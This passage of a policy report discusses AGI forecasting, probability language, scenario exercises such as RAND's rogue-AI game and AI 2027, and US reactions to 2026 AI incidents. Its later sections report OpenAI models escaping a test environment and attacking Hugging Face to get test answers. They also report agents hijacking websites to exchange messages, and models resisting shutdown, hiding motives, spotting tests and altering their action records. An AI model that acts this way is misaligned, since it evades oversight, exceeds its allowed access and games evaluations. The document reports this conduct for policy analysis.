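Accuracy on short-range questions is even less help in judging forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. The finding rests on only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so a link could still appear when more answers come in. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

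Officials can't settle disagreements about catastrophe by waiting to see who is right, either. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 95% chance of five years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.5% chance, so five quiet years would be little evidence for either over the other. It would take about 250 quiet years for the evidence to favour the second by ten to one, which is too late to be useful. Smaller accidents are more common and so easier to forecast and score, but officials would still need a reason to think they are a good guide to the large ones.

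An official can fairly conclude that experts have underestimated AI's near-term abilities and may still be doing so. This doesn't mean that they have also underestimated the risk of disaster. Faster progress could raise that risk by leaving less time to prepare, but it could also lower it by bringing better defences, and the scores can't show which effect is larger.

### What "likely" means

In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and was alarmed to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

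Experiments have since found the same confusion among ordinary readers. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but the volunteers tended to put it much closer to 50%, even when they could look up the official meanings. A later study in 24 countries found the same pattern. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

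The IPCC and the intelligence agencies publish scales that tie words to numbers, but the scales differ.

| | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | What each scale calls a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% | 20–45% | Unlikely |
| British intelligence assessments | 55–75% | 25–35% | A realistic possibility |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 0–33% | About as likely as not |

An official who moves between climate policy and security may therefore see the same word used with two different official meanings. The American rules also tell analysts not to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The two are easily confused, but a person can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads while having hardly any confidence in their estimate that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date.

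Numbers can also convey a forecast more accurately than words. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded more than 880,000 forecasts of world events into a few broad categories like those above. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that people who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. This is evidence against the objection, which analysts sometimes raise, that numbers make a guess look scientific and tempt leaders into rash decisions. However, when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. Officials are probably better off reading numbers from forecasters with a known record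 than estimating their own.

Advisers may lose little trust by giving a range. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a numerical range, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. They tested the general public, mostly with facts such as unemployment figures, so the result may not fully apply to ministers reading AGI forecasts.

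### A range, reasons and warning signs

An official most needs to know how likely very advanced AI is to arrive before the government is ready for it, and a single forecast date doesn't give that probability. Suppose a government would need five years to hire and train a team able to test such AI. Even if the median forecast is 2050, a 10% chance of arrival within five years might be enough to start hiring. A forecast with an early, a middle and a late date, each with a probability, would let the official compare the risk with the time needed to prepare.

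An official who knows the reasons for a forecast, not just the predicted date, can notice when it needs updating. For example, if an expert expects slow progress because models can't keep learning after their training, and a company then releases one that can, the official knows to ask the expert for a new forecast.

Officials can also decide in advance which warning signs would change the plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, suggests reassessing if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first sign has arguably appeared since the study came out in April 2026, because AI has rewritten a 500,000-line program in a different language. RAND also recommends matching the evidence to the decision, so safety measures should respond to what AI can do,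 while help for displaced workers can wait for changes in the job market.

Warning signs are useful only if someone checks them often enough. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. An annual review would have missed this result for months.

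Officials usually want to know what a policy would change, and ordinary forecasts don't cover this. Even an if-then forecast, which predicts what will happen if a policy is adopted, can mislead. Forecasters might correctly expect more AI accidents in countries that pass AI safety laws, simply because accidents prompt countries to pass them. An adviser who offers an if-then forecast should therefore explain how the policy is supposed to produce the effect. Alexander reports that AI forecasting programs did markedly worse on if-then questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

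### Rewriting a sentence about AGI

Any ministerial briefing could include the sentence "Experts say AGI is likely by 2050." It leaves out which experts, what they mean by AGI and how likely they think it is. If it is based on the institute's 2026 panel, it is also wrong, because the panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance by then, which American intelligence agencies would call "unlikely".

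The same survey provides enough for a better version:

Answers from AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with about a 20% chance that it will not arrive this century. AGI here means AI on sale to the public that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Other groups, using other definitions, expect it much sooner. National security specialists, for example, gave a median of 2032. Experts have recently underestimated AI's progress on technical tests, so the early dates deserve particular attention. The surveyed AI experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by about 2030. If AI does so before 2028, that would be a good reason to survey them again.

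This takes about a minute to read aloud. If the minister has time for only one sentence, it should be the first, with the definition ready because someone will probably ask for it.

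## What do scenarios and simulation exercises add to a briefing?

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A scenario is a story about one way the future could go, in which each event follows plausibly from the last. In a simulation exercise, people take roles inside a scenario and decide what to do. A forecast might persuade an official that a major AI cyberattack is worth preparing for, and a scenario could show how one might unfold. An exercise might reveal that none of the participants know who has the authority to shut down a data centre.

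### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

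1. An expert told the group that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible.
2. The group questioned the expert, discussed its aims and options, and agreed on advice for the president.
3. The story then jumped forward a week. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they did not communicate, so their aims were unknown.
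4. The group advised the president again.
5. In the debrief, participants judged their earlier choices. Some groups also worked backwards to what the government could have done before the crisis.

Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts looked for recurring points. In every session, participants' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they thought it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, for instance around Taiwan. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the second week's response.

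All four groups wanted to shut down only the machines at risk, but doubted the government could do it. They also wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before such a crisis. Two groups discussed the public's role and could not agree whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous robots themselves.

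Some of these ideas, such as better protection for power and water systems, would help no matter who the attacker was. But the organisers set out to learn which capabilities and plans people wanted, so they were almost certain to get a list of requests. They also chose to emphasise loss of control, so the exercise is no evidence of how likely it is. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single session. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, so the recurring points mostly show what people who study these subjects think. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups some of what earlier ones asked for, such as a fast way to identify an attacker, which would show whether it helps.

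### Exercises on other crises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a different scenario. Participants learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or slowing China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. The exercise doesn't seem to have settled this disagreement, but it showed which assumption lay behind each recommendation, which is useful for a minister to know.

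Senior officials were much better represented in three European exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 of them at each. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis in which criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer and so had some influence over it. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and that influence no longer helped.

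The officials in the exercise had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. The exercise is stronger evidence than a wish list because observers could watch the delay happen. The scenario didn't require AGI, so an official who thinks AGI is far away could still take it seriously.

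RAND's largest published series of exercises involved 119 people in ten sessions on an AI-designed virus that escaped by accident. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' top priority was better surveillance and early warning of biological threats. These measures would also help against a natural pandemic.

### The British scenarios for 2030

In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, working quickly to have them ready for the Bletchley summit. The team chose five major uncertainties and took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, and experts then voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most varied and informative. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty. The table shows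 three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | Anyone can use very capable models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | Technology firms' narrow AI automates jobs, and the public reacts angrily |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | Authorities struggle with a mass of different systems, some built for malicious use |
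| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | Very capable general AI spreads quickly, and one system may be impossible to test fully |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere |

GO-Science's scenarios leave out new British policy so that departments can test their own. A plan to retrain redundant workers, for example, might work well if AI disappoints but be overwhelmed if AI disrupts the workforce. GO-Science also deliberately left out any mostly pleasant future, so the fact that all five scenarios are worrying doesn't mean that things will probably go badly.

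GO-Science warned that parts of its earlier scenarios might date quickly, but did not publish them until April 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced them in June 2026. It cites METR's estimate that in March 2024 AI could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that by February 2026 it could do the same with tasks that take 12 hours. "AI Disappoints" is the most outdated of the earlier scenarios. Even in the slowest of the new ones, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. "Knife's Edge" is probably closest to the world of late 2026, but it assumed that few people would have access to advanced AI, whereas Chinese developers now release capable models for anyone to download.

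The new set also shows how far official thinking has moved from narrow AI. It leaves out the 2023 scenario in which narrow systems took people's jobs, and its new capability scale describes the most capable general-purpose systems. In the fastest scenario, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and systems with aims their developers did not intend pose severe risks. In 2016 the White House had advised that such fears should hardly affect policy, but ten years later a British government office was asking every department to test its plans against them.

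GO-Science did not estimate how likely each of its five scenarios is, so a department that can prepare for only two of them will also need forecasts.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that was intended as a prediction. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, and the United States and China race each other. In one ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030, and in the other, a slowdown turns out well.

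Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they drew on trends, wargames and experts' comments to write *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time, each building on the last, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it again. They wrote the disastrous ending first and later added a hopeful one from roughly the same starting point.

Vice President JD Vance is the clearest case of a senior American official who read the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, name him among its readers. Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about it on a New York Times podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance appeared on the podcast later that month and said he was worried and had read Kokotajlo's paper. That doesn't mean he accepted it, and the White House's AI Action Plan two months later did not mention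 AGI. Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

Many readers took the title to mean that AGI would probably arrive by 2027. The team meant that 2027 was the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each later year a bit less. 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still expects AGI to come later.

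The team has since changed its forecasts in both directions. In the table, "automated coding" means that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. An "automated researcher" is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI likeliest in 2027, but with a median date somewhat later |
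| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of an automated researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Whole team: automated researcher likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Earlier, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said that several press reports about its forecasts contained substantial errors. The team's forecasts had moved somewhat later, but 2027 had never been its median.

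The main reason for the November change was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put events five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the five-month figure is less precise than it sounds.

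The scenario's technical predictions have been more accurate than its political ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reviewed it in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, when they still thought events were running somewhat behind it. The chapter on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, was close to what happened. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026, and the update counts the public's attention to AI as the biggest miss. An official should therefore trust the chapters on governments less than those on software, although both are written with the same confidence.

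### Precision, and stories that seem too likely

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, objects that forecasts like *AI 2027* give an "illusion of precision" to dubious assumptions, which helps companies and defence contractors exaggerate the threat. The *AI 2027* team's record partly supports the complaint about precision. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the team inferred in November. But that mistake underestimated the pace of AI progress, which doesn't fit the charge of exaggeration. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero, which is at least as overconfident as anything in the scenario.

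A detailed scenario can also mislead by seeming more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though its scenario couldn't happen without the break in relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

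Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. AI automates coding, AI then automates AI research, progress accelerates, a company misses the signs that its model has aims of its own, and the government lets the company carry on. Each step is likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, and with ten such steps it would be about 11%.

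Multiplying the steps of one story gives the chance of that path only, and other routes may lead to the same outcome. If half of the futures that leave the path still end in loss of control, the total chance is 33% plus half of 67%, or about 66%. A sceptic who treats the 33% as the total chance is also making a mistake.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* shows how easily a good story can replace an estimate of probability. The advocacy group called the scenario compelling and asked how likely it was. It cited recent news, including a call for Google's staff to speed up, and concluded, perhaps rightly, that people should take the timeline seriously, but it didn't estimate the scenario's probability.

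Kokotajlo's best defence of scenarios is that writing one can expose an unworkable plan, whether or not the scenario comes true. On a podcast from Lawfare, which covers national security law, he argued that many plans fail when someone works through what carrying them out would involve. A minister who expects to "muddle through" can at least try to write down how. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team did this for its own preferred policy. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This second scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Since the team now writes both kinds in the same detailed style, an official should check which kind they are reading.

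### Do exercises change later decisions?

There is little evidence that scenarios and simulation exercises change what policymakers do afterwards. Smith and colleagues recorded what participants said during the exercise, but report no follow-up of what they did back at work. RAND's summaries of its other exercises also cover only the discussions. GO-Science reports that departments have used its scenarios to test policies, but this is the office's own account and doesn't show that the scenarios changed any policy. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that a Canadian think tank ran with the office that supports Canada's prime minister. Its organisers thanked participants for their feedback during and after the workshop, but people can find an exercise useful without acting on it afterwards.

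An exercise might also make people worse at judging how likely its scenario is. Participants in Robot Insurgency spent about half of the session treating a rogue AI as a fact, which could make one seem more likely afterwards. An organiser could check by asking participants to estimate the likelihood before and after, since nothing in the exercise is a reason for their estimates to rise. To measure the effect on decisions, the organiser could choose participants at random, as in a trial of briefings.

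An exercise that finds the right problem may still not lead to action. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived more than three years later, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. After an AI exercise, somebody should write down each gap, name the official who has to close it, and set a date to check that it has been closed.

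## Did the demonstrations and incidents of 2026 change officials' minds?

In 2026 officials could see dangerous AI systems in real events, not just in exercises. One company built a model so good at breaking into computers that it withheld the model from the public, and another admitted that its models had attacked a different firm. If officials respond mainly to what they can see, these events should have influenced them more than ten years of forecasts had. Attention to advanced AI rose sharply, and some officials changed what they said about its dangers. The White House took emergency action, mostly against cyberattacks, but Congress had passed none of its main AI safety bills by early December.

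### Alarm over Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It released the model only to about 50 companies and organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems before criminals had a similar tool. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, Lawfare, 2026), some of these organisations warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure.

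A White House briefing reportedly alarmed Vice President Vance, who then held a call with the heads of AI companies, and the Treasury met with banks to discuss the threat. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with the discussions, but the account fits what officials did next.

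The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, even though the government was fighting the company in court. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Amodei insisted on limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* reports that the Treasury and other agencies still wanted access to Mythos.

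Some officials therefore both feared the model and wanted it. One complained to Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and succeeding. A frightening demonstration can also be advertising, so officials had reason to check the company's claims, and in this case they could. The National Security Agency was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Government specialists can confirm that a flaw is real, which they can't do with a forecast of AGI.

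Members of Congress also heard about Mythos on 16 April, at the House roundtable where Representative Eric Burlison praised automated factories. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports that members also asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images that use real people's likenesses, and AI's energy use. One worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research.

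These members discussed narrow and advanced AI together. This meant that future dangers were raised, but it left little time to examine any of them.

### From a voluntary review to a ban

The White House began to reconsider ideas it had rejected. In Paris in February 2025, Vance had said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In spring 2026, administration officials were still pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop state AI safety bills. After Mythos, the White House discussed having the government review new models before release. It also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, early access to their models.

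Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, credits Mythos with this change. The timing supports that, but one of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said officials had been working on one plan before Anthropic released Mythos. Under that plan, the Pentagon would test AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. Many of the other ideas came from the Biden order that Trump had revoked. A visible danger may have mainly made old policies acceptable rather than creating new ones.

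Agreement within the administration took longer. National security officials feared a major cyberattack, while economic and technology advisers didn't want to slow the use of AI. On 21 May the White House again delayed an executive order. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow progress. In early June, after objections from people close to Silicon Valley, the White House issued an order that only set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before releasing them.

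On 12 June the government used export controls, which normally limit what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It also held back the public release of OpenAI's latest model. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the crackdown to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the government was responding to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was present in many openly available models. By 1 July officials had lifted the restrictions on both companies.

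In about ten weeks, the administration considered a review, adopted a voluntary one, imposed a ban and lifted it. Officials took the danger seriously, but they had not settled on how large it was or what to do about it. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order says it creates no licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the process, so outsiders can't tell how carefully officials judge a model.

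### Rogue agents and an absent Congress

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. No one had told them to. The incident was a small example of loss of control, which earlier witnesses had described to Congress only as a possibility.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that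 models can resist by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Researchers have already caught models trying all three.

On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May and used it to exchange messages, and that company officials had known for weeks. A few days later, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other sites.

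Yet Congress did very little. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found no committee preparing a hearing six weeks after the Kill Switch Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan had each asked for one, and 20 representatives had signed a letter to the Speaker. A staff member told Irwin that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September. The House met briefly to pass a funding bill, and its leaders then cancelled two weeks of work so members could campaign. Those who remained in Washington also had a war with Iran and several ethics scandals to deal with.

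The White House reacted much faster to Mythos, which had not attacked anyone but seemed to threaten banks and infrastructure, than to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted. The Hugging Face attack had no sympathetic victim, and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face. Officials may respond less to the incidents they can see than to the harm they can imagine following from them.

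### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted the warning about extinction on 8 September. Samuel Marks, one of the current employees who publicly agreed, wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years".

Calls for action in Congress came within three days, mostly from Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Moran, who had already sponsored the Kill Switch Act, was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish". Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the federal deficit, because even the industry wanted it. Reuters also reported that a growing number of lawmakers wanted new rules (*More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

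A former employee's post seems to have drawn a faster response from Congress than an attack by AI agents, which is the opposite of what Kingdon's model of agenda-setting would predict. This isn't a clean test of the model, however, because Coxon's post came four days after the news about the German website, and members who had ignored one incident may have found a series of them harder to dismiss. Legislators also needed some technical knowledge to see why an escaped test model mattered, but they needed none to understand Coxon, who had given up a job and company shares to warn that everyone might die.

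### The Sanders briefing

In April, Sanders held a public event at the Capitol with American and Chinese scientists. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* quotes his complaint that there had been "no serious discussion" in the Senate of the threat from AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists.

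Five months later Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private briefing. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers for the one-hour session: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. No AI company was due to speak.

The briefing took place on 16 September. Hinton said afterwards that Congress had "perhaps a year" to set limits on AI, HuffPost Greece reported, and warned that systems able to improve themselves could escape human control. In Cirrone (2026), *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, but he has campaigned for this for years and is not a neutral judge. It is unclear how many senators attended, which ones they were,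 or whether the briefing reached people who were not already worried.

Cotra was one of the few people who could tell senators what investigators had found. But Cotra had also written that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, and the other two speakers were at least as well known for warning about extreme risks. Senators would have needed another speaker to hear the case against these fears.

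### A hearing about where AI is heading

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Its chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had already written a letter about the Hugging Face attack. The subcommittee mainly deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, another sign that no committee of Congress is clearly responsible for AI.

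In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) used the attack to explain where AI development was heading. The attack involved about a thousand agents, and Kokotajlo said an AI company that automated its research could have groups hundreds of times larger. According to the testimony, people now manage AI much as they manage employees, but after full automation they would be more like a company's board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on. Kokotajlo put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%, the same estimate as in August.

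Kokotajlo then gave three reasons why people might fail to notice when AI was pursuing the wrong goals:

- Models increasingly know when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.
- Developers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but this is becoming harder.
- Models are becoming better than people at hacking, and some have already tried to alter the records of what they did.

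Bengio's international review supports the first reason. The third is more speculative as applied to a large, successful cover-up. Still, anyone who wanted Congress to think beyond cyberattacks could learn from Kokotajlo's argument. He began with an event the senators had heard of and described what would change if the agents were more capable and numerous.

Kokotajlo also asked for two specific measures. The first was more openness. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had only six days on the company's premises. The second was for OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10%. More openness would help whether or not Kokotajlo's forecast is right. The case for the cut depends much more on the forecast, because the cut would be a major sacrifice for the companies.

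### What happened to the bills

By September a senator who was worried about AI had several bills to choose from.

| Bill | Main provision | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | Government could order a company to shut down a dangerous model | Introduced but not law |
| Senator John Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Companies would have to build a switch and would control it | Another Republican senator objected |
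| Bill by Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Would address catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats | Talks stalled; not law |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill | A safety board would set binding standards and see new models 45 days before release | Cruz objected |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator was working | Introduced but not law |

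The bill by Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar had the best prospects, because Thune led the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chaired the committee responsible for it. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. By 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), it was unclear whether senators could introduce any bill before the November election.

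Kennedy and Warner tried unanimous consent, a quicker route that passes a bill without a formal vote if no senator objects. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. HuffPost Greece reported that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, worried about how a compulsory kill switch would affect innovation. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) describes Kennedy's bill as giving the switch to the government, but Everett and Gold, who interviewed Kennedy, report that companies would control it. Who controls the switch matters because a company might hesitate to shut down a profitable model, while critics of a government switch fear political abuse.

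One objection is enough to block such a request, so these failures are little evidence of how many senators supported either bill. Warner told colleagues that every member he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz shared the concern about AI safety but objected to giving so much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws. Both sides agreed that AI could be dangerous but disagreed about who should have power over the companies, and another alarming demonstration would not settle that disagreement.

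On the same day, 29 September, President Trump had lunch with the heads of AI companies. They signed a joint commitment that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely, and said it might "over time" make sense to turn the agreed steps into law. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation.

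Some AI companies were asking for regulation. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* describes AI company heads calling for a slowdown while Trump wanted to speed up, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bipartisan Senate talks. Companies may prefer rules that suit them, but given their support, the president's opposition and the short time before the election explain the delay better than a lack of visible danger does.

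None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. Congress returned after the election, but the members calling for action increasingly spoke of the new Congress in January. Reason reported in November that Casar wanted the new Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause.

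### Whose minds changed?

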